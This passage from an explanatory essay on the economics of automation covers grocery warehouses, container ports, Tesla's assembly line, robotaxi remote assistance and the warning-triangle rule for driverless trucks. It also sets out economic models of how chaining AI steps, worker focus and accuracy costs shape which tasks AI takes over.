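| Warehouse, half full | $5 | $20 | $16 | $41 |

Automation cuts the labour cost of picking by 80%, but the total cost falls by only 16%, even if the warehouse is full. Below about 63% of capacity, picking in the shop is cheaper, because the supermarket can send shop staff home when orders are slow but pays for the robots regardless.

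Kroger, an American supermarket chain, ran into both problems. In 2018 it agreed to build up to 20 warehouses with Ocado. It had opened eight by November 2025, when it announced that it would close three, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. It expected charges of about $2.6 billion and later agreed to pay Ocado $350 million. Kroger had hardly any shops in Florida and had to find customers for a large warehouse there, starting with almost none. The company said it would use its shops and outside delivery firms more, and keep automated warehouses for areas with dense enough demand. Sobeys, Ocado's Canadian partner, had postponed a warehouse in Vancouver in 2024 because online grocery shopping was growing more slowly than expected.

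The robots may have saved labour even at the warehouses that closed. Ocado closed its own oldest automated warehouse, in Hatfield, in 2023 and moved the orders to a newer one in Luton that needed fewer people per order. There were too few orders to fill every site, so it made sense to keep the most productive.

### What ports automated

When a ship arrives at a container terminal, dockworkers called lashers remove the steel rods and locks that hold the containers in place. A quay crane lifts each container ashore, a vehicle takes it to the yard, and a yard crane stacks it until a truck or train collects it.

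*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones. It counted a port as using automated equipment if at least one of its terminals did.

| Equipment | US ports | Foreign ports | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 | Clerks at some terminals check the captured data |
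| Automated yard cranes | 4 | 9 | Remote operators guide some containers for the last few inches |
| Driverless yard vehicles | 1 | 7 | Technicians repair them and deal with unexpected problems |
| Remote-controlled quay cranes | 0 | 6 | An operator controls the crane from an office |

A remote-controlled crane still has an operator. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 report from the OECD's transport body, found that no terminal had completely automated its quay cranes, according to Hansa (2021), a shipping magazine. It counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity, mostly in the yard. The yard is fenced off and a computer tracks the position of every container, whereas quay cranes work on ships that move on the water and carry different cargo each time.

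None of the equipment in the table lashes containers. Identec Solutions, a supplier of port technology, lists lashing and handling twist-locks (the fasteners at the containers' corners) as separate steps from operating the crane. Lashers work in narrow gaps between containers, with heavy rods that may be rusty or jammed.

### Labour and productivity at automated ports

Automation can reduce the labour needed for each quay crane by 50% to 60%, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*. The conventional crew in that comparison includes eight tractor drivers, four people directing traffic under the crane, two crane operators and a signaller. Replacing the tractors with driverless vehicles removes the eight drivers, or 53% of those 15 people, which accounts for most of the saving without any change to the crane. In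 the yard, one supervisor can manage three or four automated cranes.

The effect on a whole port is much smaller. A 2022 study for the dockworkers' union found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, or about 650, SupplyChainBrain reports. An earlier study for the employers concluded that automation had increased growth without reducing opportunities for dockworkers. Each study supports its sponsor, but both could be partly right, because a terminal can use less labour per container while handling more containers.

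One American port operator interviewed by GAO built an automated terminal on empty land next to its existing site. The equipment needed fewer workers, but the extra volume created hundreds of jobs. Another spent ten years combining its existing terminals into a single automated one and doubled its capacity. It cut dockworkers' jobs and added skilled ones. Its total labour costs rose, partly because the business had grown, and the new equipment broke down more often than the old.

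The evidence on productivity is mostly unfavourable. The Forum concluded that automated ports were "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts" and that size, location and organisation mattered more. Two terminal operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower after several years, which they hadn't expected. Others said that automated cranes could stack containers more densely and work around the clock. GAO found too little data to measure the effect and relied on interviews with 34 ports, companies, unions and other organisations.

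Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union* gives a more precise figure, that automated ports are 7% to 15% less productive, which the union's study credits to the Forum. The range seems to come originally from a 2017 McKinsey survey of people in the industry, so it reflects their impressions at an early stage. A later survey reported by PortEconomics covered 32 of 62 automated terminals and found that most of the expected benefits had materialised. Managers who chose to automate may judge the result generously, but some of the benefits they wanted were unrelated to speed. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* lists continuous operation, lower emissions and fewer interruptions from illness or strikes among their motives.

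Automated equipment is expensive, so volume matters as much for a port as for a grocery warehouse. Some American ports and operators told GAO that automated cranes and vehicles could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for themselves, by which time they might need replacing. The Forum recommends automation for terminals with steady traffic and advises caution at those that mainly move containers between ships, because their volumes fluctuate. But Singapore, one of the largest ports of that kind, told GAO that this traffic was a key reason to automate. Faster cranes may not help much if trucks and warehouses can't keep up, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024), which also draws on GAO's interviews.

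### When firms brought people back

Some firms have reversed their automation. One terminal operator told GAO that it had tried controlling yard cranes remotely, found that they worked more slowly and went back to conventional ones. In 2022, Ports of Auckland in New Zealand gave up a six-year project to automate its container carriers. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025. Four months later, the company had stopped using the system in its operations, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), though it kept the underlying technology.

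A well-known case is Tesla's Model 3 factory in California. Carmakers have long used robots to weld and paint car bodies, but they leave most of the final assembly to people because it involves flexible parts such as cables, seats and trim. Tesla tried to automate much more of it. The company had planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, but it made only 2,425 in the whole last quarter of that year. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "humans are underrated" and that Tesla's excessive automation had been a mistake.

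An assembly line keeps moving only if every station works. If 20 robots in a row each run 98% of the time, break down independently and have no stock of unfinished cars between them, the line runs only 67% of the time. Replacing the ten least reliable robots with people who are ready 99.8% of the time would raise that to at least 80%. People can be this reliable partly because they cope with small deviations. A worker who gets a slightly bent clip pushes it into place or takes another one, while a robot may stop and wait for a technician.

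Tesla kept its welding robots but removed a complicated system of conveyors, gave some steps back to people, and put up another assembly line in a tent, with much less automation. It made 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018. The reversal was not the only cause, since the extra line and a great deal of overtime also helped.

One of the robots that failed was supposed to place glass-fibre mats on top of the battery pack. It had trouble picking up the soft material and delayed production. Musk later said that the battery team thought the mats were there to reduce noise, while the noise team thought they were for fire safety. Tesla recorded the sound in a car with the mats and one without, found no difference and stopped fitting them, so neither a robot nor a person had to do that step.

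## When does a leftover step keep a person on the job?

A leftover step can occupy a person all day even if it takes only a few minutes, because somebody may have to stay beside the machine in case the step is needed. If someone can do it from an office or at a fixed time, it may take little more than those few minutes. Whether the step keeps a person on the job depends mostly on when and where someone has to do it, and on whether any trained person can do it.

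### Six conditions

| Condition | Ties a person to one machine | Lets one person serve many machines |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The step arises every few minutes | It arises every few weeks |
| Timing | It can arise at any moment | It arises at a known time, such as the end of a trip |
| Speed of response | Someone must act within seconds | The machine can stop safely and wait |
| Bodily presence | Someone must touch the machine during the journey | Advice over a data link is enough |
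| Separability | The helper must have followed everything that happened before | A newcomer can deal with the step straight away |
| Law and liability | A rule names the driver, or one person must answer for the result | Any trained employee may do it |

These conditions work in combination. Loading a trailer is physical work, but it happens at a known time and place, so one dock worker can serve many trucks a day. A remote driver might be able to brake for a stalled car over a video link, but would have to respond almost at once, and so could look after only one truck at a time.

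Engineers can sometimes change a condition that keeps a person on the job. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), says that a truck should stay safe even if no specialist answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Because the truck can wait, nobody has to be watching it when the problem arises.

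It is easy to overlook whether a leftover step can be separated from the rest of the job. A helper who joins halfway may take longer to understand the situation than to resolve it, and people who check AI output face the same difficulty. Remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, mostly avoid this because the car sends a specific question, such as whether the cabin is clean or which way to go round an obstacle.

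### How pooling works

Suppose each machine needs six minutes of help an hour, at moments nobody can predict. If the helper has to be on board, each machine needs one person, who spends the other 54 minutes waiting. If the helper can work remotely, the firm can use pooling, which means letting one person serve the leftover steps of many machines. A remote helper who is busy 70% of the time does 42 minutes of work an hour, enough for seven machines. More generally, if each machine needs *h* minutes of help an hour and staff are busy for a share *u* of their time, then

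$$\text{machines per person} = \frac{60\,u}{h}$$

The table applies this to a fleet of 420 machines, with remote staff busy 70% of the time.

| Help needed per machine | People on duty if help must be on board | People on duty if help can be remote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes an hour | 420 | 120 |
| 6 minutes an hour | 420 | 60 |
| 3 minutes an hour | 420 | 30 |
| 1 minute an hour | 420 | 10 |

While the helper rides along on the machine, better software saves no labour. Moving the helper off the machine cuts the staff from 420 to 60, or by 86%, even if the software doesn't improve. After that, halving the need for help doubles the number of machines per person from seven to 14, but cuts the staff by only another 30.

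Staff can't be busy all the time, because requests for help come irregularly. If requests arise at random and take two minutes each on average, a machine waits about 2.3 minutes when one helper serves seven machines. If ten helpers share 70 machines, the average wait is only about six seconds, although each helper is just as busy. A large fleet can therefore get help faster with the same number of staff per machine.

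Breaks add to staffing costs. At May Mobility, a self-driving company in Michigan, most remote assistants work from 9:45 to 6:00. They are active for 6 hours 55 minutes, or 84% of the shift, according to the company's reply to Markey.

Pooling also fails if too many machines need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dead traffic lights and sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo later said the surge of requests had created a backlog and contributed to congestion. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them or take robotaxis out of service.

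### Robotaxis without drivers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

That is 43 vehicles per agent, but not all of them are moving at once. If they average 20 miles an hour, four million miles a week means about 1,190 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. If agents are busy 70% of the time, each moving vehicle takes about 2.5 minutes of agent time per hour. Waymo doesn't publish the true figure.

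Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. A human driver would need about 30 minutes per ride at the same speed, including the trips to pick people up. Remote assistance therefore uses about 6% of the hours that drivers would, but it still takes nearly 300 full-time employees.

According to Waymo's reply to Markey, an agent typically spends only seconds on a request and then returns to a shared pool. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question before the agent answers. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially but treats the numbers as a trade secret.

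Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Total interactions would have dropped by about 89% if all other requests had stayed constant, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

The need for human help may not fall steadily as fleets expand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. A company can need less help per mile in its old cities but still have to hire staff because it is opening new ones.

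Waymo describes its remote staff as a relatively small portion of the people who support its fleet. In its letter, it also lists mechanics, electricians, security guards and "service specialists" who prepare the cars for passengers. Waymo mentions hundreds of job opportunities in the cities it serves but doesn't give the hours these other workers put in, so the 6% is a lower limit.

Cars have to be cleaned by hand, but one person can clean many in a shift because the work can usually wait until they are at a depot. If each of the 3,000 cars needed 20 minutes of cleaning a day, cleaning would take 1,000 hours, compared with 1,680 hours of remote assistance.

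In *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026), Reist interviewed a depot worker who had found human faeces, and worse, in the back seat. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) links the mess to the absence of a driver to deter bad behaviour. If that is right, automating the driving has created more cleaning.

Shutting a door is a harder case, because the car can't go back to the depot with a door open. In early 2026 Waymo ran a pilot in Atlanta that paid DoorDash couriers about $11 to go to a stranded car and close its door. The job has to be done by hand and nobody can predict when it will come up, but it is rare, needs no training, and can wait a few minutes. Waymo could therefore pay for each closed door instead of keeping an employee near every car.

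Some of the work falls on public services. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to find firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have woken the passenger, but here firefighters responded, and their time doesn't appear in any robotaxi company's staffing figures.

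### The warning-triangle rule

The law can keep a person on the job even if the step hardly ever arises. In the United States, the driver of a truck that stops on the road or shoulder, other than for traffic, must switch on the hazard lights and put out warning devices within ten minutes. The devices are three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (burning signal flares), according to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's notice *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Land Line, a truckers' magazine, adds that one device goes about 100 feet from the truck in each direction.

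A driverless truck can't do this. Someone from a roadside team could, but the ten-minute limit makes that expensive. Even if helpers set off at once and drive at 60 miles an hour, each can cover only ten miles of road in either direction, so a 240-mile route would need 12 people on duty around the clock. If the company has 12 trucks on the road at a time, that is as many people as it would need to put one in each cab. With 240 trucks, there would be one helper for every 20.

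Waymo and Aurora asked for a five-year exemption so they could use flashing beacons on the cab, and FMCSA (2023) invited comments on the request. The agency refused it in December 2024 (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2024). Land Line reports that the agency found the proposal didn't include enough monitoring controls. Aurora sued two weeks later, according to CDLLife's *Driverless trucking company takes FMCSA to court in war over warning triangles* (2025).

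Aurora launched its driverless service in spring 2025 despite the refusal. The company told Land Line that it had effective processes for placing the warning devices (*Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation*, 2025). But Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who was lobbying for the exemption, wrote that developers "cannot scale the service" without it. Wolf had an interest in exaggerating the problem, but the two statements are compatible, because a company with a handful of trucks can send a person along with each one if it gives up the labour savings it hoped for.

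FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025, and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. FMCSA granted another waiver for April to July, which Kodiak also used (FMCSA, 2026). During the first waiver, 34 Aurora trucks drove over 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total. At 60 miles an hour, that distance takes more than 8,000 hours. If the law had required a person on board each truck to put out triangles, people would have ridden for all of those hours to cover nearly ten hours of stops.

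FMCSA granted the full exemption in October 2026. Cruz (2026) reports in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* that it runs until 7 October 2031 and covers other companies' Level 4 trucks if those companies notify the agency and meet the conditions. The beacons must start within five minutes, and operators must submit annual reports and report certain crashes within five days. Trucks that carry hazardous materials don't qualify, and neither do ordinary trucks, whose drivers must still put out triangles.

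The new reporting duties seem to address the agency's earlier complaint about monitoring. The change of government in January 2025 may also have mattered, since both studies Aurora submitted in 2026 dated from 2022, well before the refusal.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, opposed the exemption, arguing that Aurora's evidence covered too few weather, lighting and road conditions. Other groups worried about curves and hills. Their concern has some force, because a triangle placed before the top of a hill can warn drivers who can't yet see the truck or a light on its cab. The agency still concluded that the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles, partly because nobody has to walk along the road to place them.

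The exemption removes only the need to put out warning triangles. Someone still has to repair a burst tyre, but they no longer have to arrive within ten minutes, so one team can cover a much longer stretch of road.

Legal requirements like this have disappeared before. Forrester, a research firm, compares the triangle rule to a British law that made someone carry a red flag at least 60 yards ahead of a moving road locomotive. Parliament repealed it in 1896, after three decades. Rules can also set the number of helpers. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis and have since relaxed the ratio, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Under the old ratio, Waymo's 1,190 moving cars would need about 400 people on duty, however rarely the cars needed help.

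### Other ways to get rid of a step

A firm that can't automate a leftover step, or get the rule behind it changed, may be able to redesign the product or the site. For example, in August 2026 Waymo added the Ojai, an electric van with powered sliding doors, to its fleet of Jaguar cars in Los Angeles (Garcia, 2026, *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*). The van can close its own doors, so it doesn't need a courier to do it. The Jaguars will still need help until Waymo retires them, so a redesign removes the work only as fast as the firm replaces its fleet.

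Redesign can also turn a hands-on step into one that a person can do remotely. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour. Otherwise the car might have to wait for a Tesla employee or the emergency services to come and move it.

Dropping the step, as Tesla did with its battery mats, is cheaper still, but the firm first has to know what the step is for. A simple sound test was enough for the mats. Testing whether a stopped truck is as safe without warning triangles is much harder. Crashes into stopped trucks are rare, so ten hours of using flashing beacons without a crash is very little evidence.

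A firm can also leave the step to the customer. People collect their meals from delivery robots at the kerb, and robotaxi passengers lift their own suitcases into the boot, which a taxi driver might have done for them. This saves the company money only if customers do the work, and in Atlanta some passengers left the car doors open.

Finally, a firm can pay another firm to do the step. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, where vendors help oversee them. The depot worker in Reist's interview was a contractor, according to AV Club's *Read This*. Contracting the work out may lower its cost, but it doesn't reduce the hours it takes. It also makes those hours harder to count, since Waymo's figure of 70 covers the agents in the Philippines but not the people who clean the cars.

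## Why does automating a step depend on the steps around it?

Whether a firm benefits from giving a step to AI depends partly on who does the steps before and after it. Automation may save little time if a person has to check every step, but it can save a lot if the AI does five steps in a row and a person checks once at the end. Automating a step that AI does badly may also be worthwhile if it gives a person more time for the other steps. Firms that judge each step separately can therefore misjudge which steps people should keep.

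### One check for several steps

Demirer and colleagues model a workflow as a fixed sequence of steps. A firm can leave each step to a person, augment it with AI, or automate it as part of an AI chain, in which a person checks only the last output.

Suppose that giving AI its instructions and checking the result takes *c* minutes, and that AI gets the step right with probability *q*. The person tries again after every failure, so a single augmented step takes *c*/*q* minutes on average. A chain works only if AI gets every step right, so a chain of *n* steps takes

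$$\frac{c}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

minutes, where *c* is the checking time for the last step alone.

Suppose a workflow has five steps, and a person needs five minutes to check either a single step's output or the final result of all five. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking every step separately and retrying the failures takes 28 minutes on average. Running the steps as a chain, checking only the final result and restarting if it is wrong, takes 8.5 minutes. If AI gets each step right only half the time, separate checks take 50 minutes and the chain takes 160, because all five steps succeed together in only one attempt out of 32.

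### Why AI may get a step that a person does better

The paper's main example has three steps. The numbers have no units, but it is easiest to read them as minutes.

| Step | Time for a person | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person |
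| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If each step goes to either the person or AI, depending on which takes fewer minutes for that step alone, the workflow takes 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, it takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times out of four, so the person checks nearly four results on average, but each check takes only four minutes.

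Most of the saving comes from the first step, because nobody checks its result separately when it is part of the chain. AI is very reliable at this step, but checking the result takes as long as doing the work, so automating the step alone saves nothing.

AI is bad at the second step, and chaining it with only the third step would increase the pair's time from 10.4 minutes to 14.8. The second step goes to AI only because it comes between the first and the third. If a person did it, somebody would have to check the first step's output or do the first step by hand, and either would take at least 25 minutes.

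This result depends on the strong assumption that checking the final output reveals any earlier mistake. That is reasonable for a computer program that either runs correctly or doesn't, but less so for a report, which can read well and still rest on the wrong data. If the person had to check all three outputs after each attempt, the chain would take 127 minutes. Demirer and colleagues note that longer chains could take somewhat longer to check without changing the logic. In this example, the chain would stay faster than the 35.4-minute arrangement as long as the final check took less than about nine minutes.

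The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the previous ones. If AI fails at the second step because it lacks information, it will probably fail again when it retries, and the person will have to step in.

### The same steps in a different order

Another of the paper's examples is a workflow with two kinds of step and two steps of each kind. The first kind takes a person eight minutes. AI gets it right 70% of the time, and each attempt takes six minutes to check. The second kind is the difficult step from the previous example, which takes a person six minutes and which AI gets right 30% of the time.

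Each step on its own is faster by hand than with AI, which would take 8.6 minutes for an easy step and 11.7 for a hard one. If easy and hard steps alternate, chains don't help either, because the fastest chain of one easy and one hard step takes 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand. So the firm uses no AI, and the workflow takes 28 minutes.

If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, which takes 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or about 12.2 minutes instead of 16. The whole workflow then takes about 24.2 minutes. The steps are the same as before, but AI now does half of them. So human steps scattered through a workflow can prevent automation even when AI could do much of the work.

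Freight has a physical version of this problem. A self-driving van would save little on the London parcel rounds, where frequent stops broke up the driving, but it would save more on a highway haul, where the driving is continuous. In both freight and AI workflows, automation saves more when the machine's steps are consecutive, because each interruption requires a person to be present in the first case and to spend time checking in the second.

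In the model, the order of the steps is fixed, but firms can sometimes change it. For instance, an analyst might approve all the data sources for a report before AI starts work, instead of approving each one as it comes up.

To compare whole workflows, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index. Imagine someone who knows in advance which steps AI will get right at the first attempt. This person puts each unbroken run of successes under one check and handles every other step separately. The index is the expected cost of that plan. If every check takes one unit of time and no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum

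$$q_1q_2 + q_2q_3 + \dots + q_{n-1}q_n$$

A higher sum means a lower index. With two success rates of 0.7 and two of 0.3, the sum is 0.63 if they alternate and 0.79 if the two high rates come first. The index only roughly predicts the cost of the best arrangement, which can be 0.8 to 4 times the index.

### How better AI can take over several steps at once

In the model, the chance that AI succeeds at a step is α^*d*, where α is the general quality of AI, from 0 to 1, and *d* is the difficulty of the step. When α is 0.9, difficulties of 0.5, 11 and 1 roughly reproduce the success rates in the three-step example. The next table applies the formula to those three steps at other values of α.

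| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | A person does all three steps | 39.0 |
| 0.70 | A person does the first two, AI the third | 36.7 |
| 0.80 | A person does the first two, AI the third | 36.0 |
| 0.85 | AI does all three, with checks after the second and third | 27.4 |
| 0.90 | AI does all three, with one check at the end | 14.9 |
| 0.95 | AI does all three, with one check at the end | 7.6 |

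Raising AI quality from 0.70 to 0.80 saves less than a minute, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 saves 21 minutes. At a quality of about 0.83, the firm hands two human steps over to AI at once, including the one that AI does worst.

The old and new arrangements take equally long at that point, so the total time doesn't drop suddenly, but each further improvement starts to save a different amount of time. Demirer and colleagues compare this with the slow arrival of benefits from steam engines, electricity and computers. This change also gives a reason for Trammell's suspicion that the gains from AI will come late and suddenly.

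The table can't show when any of this will happen, because nobody measures α directly. But it does show why a long period of AI improvements that hardly change a workflow is weak evidence that the next improvement won't change it either.

### Do people already use AI in this way?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model on two sets of data. The first is O*NET's list of the steps people carry out in each occupation. Human raters had already judged which of these steps AI could speed up, and records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude showed which ones people used it for. O*NET doesn't list the steps in the order people do them, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in order.

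The second is a catalogue of business processes such as procurement and after-sales service. Practitioners had recorded the order of the steps themselves, but the catalogue contained no information about AI, so the researchers matched each of its 13,482 steps to the most similar O*NET entry and copied that entry's labels to the step.

| Prediction | Occupations (O*NET) | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
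| Steps that AI does come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than in random orderings |
| AI is likelier to do a step if it does the one before or after | 4 to 6 percentage points likelier | Too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does less where the steps that suit it are dispersed | No detectable effect | Clear effect |

The average run is 1.45 steps, so most runs are a single step and long chains are still rare. The 4 to 6 points come from comparisons within related occupations or between steps of the same kind. Without those restrictions, the figure is about 11 points, so roughly half of the raw pattern reflects differences between kinds of work. Steps two places away made no difference in the restricted comparisons.

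To test the third prediction, the researchers compared workflows with the same share of steps that suit AI. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in dispersion was associated with a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI did. In the occupations, the estimates were close to zero. The researchers suggest that an effect of step order is easier to detect where practitioners recorded the order than where a language model guessed it.

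That is plausible, but the business-process data also have a weakness. Neighbouring steps in a process often have similar wording, so the matching may have given them the same labels whether or not people use AI for both. The occupational data could have a related problem if GPT-5-mini tends to put similar activities side by side. The researchers got the same results with ten prompts, and their method largely recovered the right order in workflows where they knew it.

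More importantly, the data don't show whether anyone checked the work between two neighbouring AI steps. Two AI steps in a row could be a real chain, with no check in between, or two separate requests, each with its own check. Demirer and colleagues describe the results as associations. To show that using AI for one step leads to using it for the next, they would need cases in which something unrelated to the work changed how much of a workflow AI did.

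### When it is cheaper not to hand a step over

These tests take jobs as they are, but in the longer run firms can also change who does which steps. In the model, a worker's pay reflects every skill the job requires, for every minute of the job, so a professor who wipes the board is paid a professor's rate for doing it. A cleaner would do it for less, but the class would have to wait while someone fetched the cleaner mid-lecture.

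The paper illustrates this with three pieces of work that need different amounts of skill and time. If hand-offs take no time, three specialists do the work at a cost of 9, compared with 30 for one person who has all the skills. If hand-offs do take time, the three specialists cost 18.5, and the cheapest arrangement, at 18, is for one person to do the first two pieces.

A simple step can therefore stay with an expensive worker because handing it off costs more than it saves. AI could make hand-offs more or less worthwhile. If AI does the hard part of a job, the firm can pay a less skilled worker to do the rest, and it wastes less money when that worker also does simple steps. But hand-offs also cost less when workers are paid less, and AI could make them quicker by writing the accompanying notes. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

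### What a person does with the time saved

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm benefits from AI because people spend less time on each unit of output. People might instead spend the same time as before and do the remaining steps better.

This idea builds on a model from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, workers who get each step right 99% of the time make a good product 82% of the time. At 95% per step, they make a good product only 36% of the time. The chances of failure at each step compounded in the same way along Tesla's line of robots, which is why it stopped so often.

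Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism. Gans explains the model in plain terms in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, using the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

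Suppose a worker has one hour for three steps, the quality of each step equals the fraction of the hour spent on it, and the output is the product of the three qualities. If the worker spends 20 minutes on each step, each quality is 0.33 and the output is 0.037. If a machine takes over one step with a quality of only 0.15, the worker can spend 30 minutes on each of the other two, and the output is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0375. The job as a whole improves slightly, even though the machine does its step less than half as well as the worker did.

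*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the newsletter writer aleximas, sets out the model's assumptions, and this example satisfies nearly all of them: qualities multiply, quality is proportional to time, the worker divides the time evenly, and the machine has a fixed quality. But firms in the model also pay rent for each machine, which the example leaves out. A machine quality of 0.15 is barely above the break-even point of 4/27, or about 0.148, so the machine raises output by just over 1%. It is worth renting only if the rent is almost nothing.

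Rent is also a reason firms may automate steps in groups. The next table uses a better machine, with a quality of 0.5, and a rent of 0.10 units of output per step.

| Steps done by machine | Worker's time for each remaining step | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 0.250 | 0.050 |

One machine leaves the firm worse off and two leave it better off, so a manager who tried them one at a time would probably give up after the first. The second machine adds more than the first because it lets the worker spend the whole hour on a single step, and the higher quality of that step multiplies the value of the other steps. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm may adopt nothing for a long time and then automate several steps together, even if the machines improve gradually. Demirer and colleagues reach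 a similar conclusion, but their reason is that automating steps together reduces the checking needed.

A firm's incentive to automate also grows as fewer human steps remain in a job. In an example from aleximas, a firm invests $10 million to automate one step. The firm keeps paying the worker's salary if 19 other steps remain, but also saves the salary if that step was the last. For this reason, aleximas expects firms to try especially hard to automate jobs with only a few main steps, such as long-haul driving. This argument applies to one worker's job, though, and moving the freight would still require other people.

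The focus mechanism works only if extra time improves the remaining steps. That seems true of preparing for a negotiation, but a clerk who has 20 minutes instead of two to copy an address won't copy it ten times better. The worker must also use the extra time to do those steps better. *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation* describes an experiment in which people completed more projects, and finished them sooner, when part of the process was automated. But those who worked alongside robots took longer over their own steps, which the researchers hadn't expected. They attribute this partly to people who like helping others and work harder for a human colleague than for a robot. Automating earlier steps also helped more than automating later ones.

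Whether the firm will need as many people afterwards depends on how much more of the product customers buy, so focus and chaining alone don't determine it.

### How much accuracy is worth buying?

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine's accuracy is fixed. In practice, a firm can often pay for a more accurate machine and has to decide how much accuracy to buy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* compares the cost of greater accuracy with the human work it saves.

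The paper measures that work by how much uncertainty is left for a person to resolve. Suppose an inspector has to decide which of eight equally likely faults a photograph shows. That takes three yes-or-no questions, since each one halves the possibilities. If AI narrows the eight faults to two, one question remains, and the inspector saves two-thirds of the work. In general, the share of human work that AI saves is

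$$r = \frac{U_{\text{start}} - U_{\text{AI}}}{U_{\text{start}} - U_{\text{required}}}$$

where the three terms are the uncertainty before anyone looks at the picture, the uncertainty after AI has looked, and the uncertainty that is acceptable in the finished work. If AI reaches the acceptable level by itself, *r* is 1 and the automation is full. Otherwise, a person does the rest.

The saving grows in proportion to the uncertainty that AI removes, but the cost grows much faster. The medium-sized system in the paper uses four times as much data as the small one and 100 times as much computation for training. With only two classes, the medium-sized system adds little because the small one already replaces most of the labour. With 500 classes, it raises the share of labour replaced from 35% to 75%, so it is more likely to be worth its cost, but a quarter of the work still remains. A firm should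 stop improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves, which often happens before full automation.

To estimate how often, the researchers trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations and measured its accuracy. They applied the results to 420 kinds of visual work from O*NET and asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate decisions each kind of work involves and checked its answers by hand.

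| Who uses each AI system | Pay for visual work that is worth automating | Through full automation | Through partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% | 95.8% | 3.8% |

The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome, even in the long run. Its estimates support this only if each firm builds its own system, in which case more than 99.99% of firms are too small to automate any visual work. If everybody shares one system, the cost of high accuracy is spread over so many users that full automation is nearly always cheaper. Sharing within an industry is enough to make 96.7% of visual work worth automating. Where AI does only part of the work, it does 93% on average.

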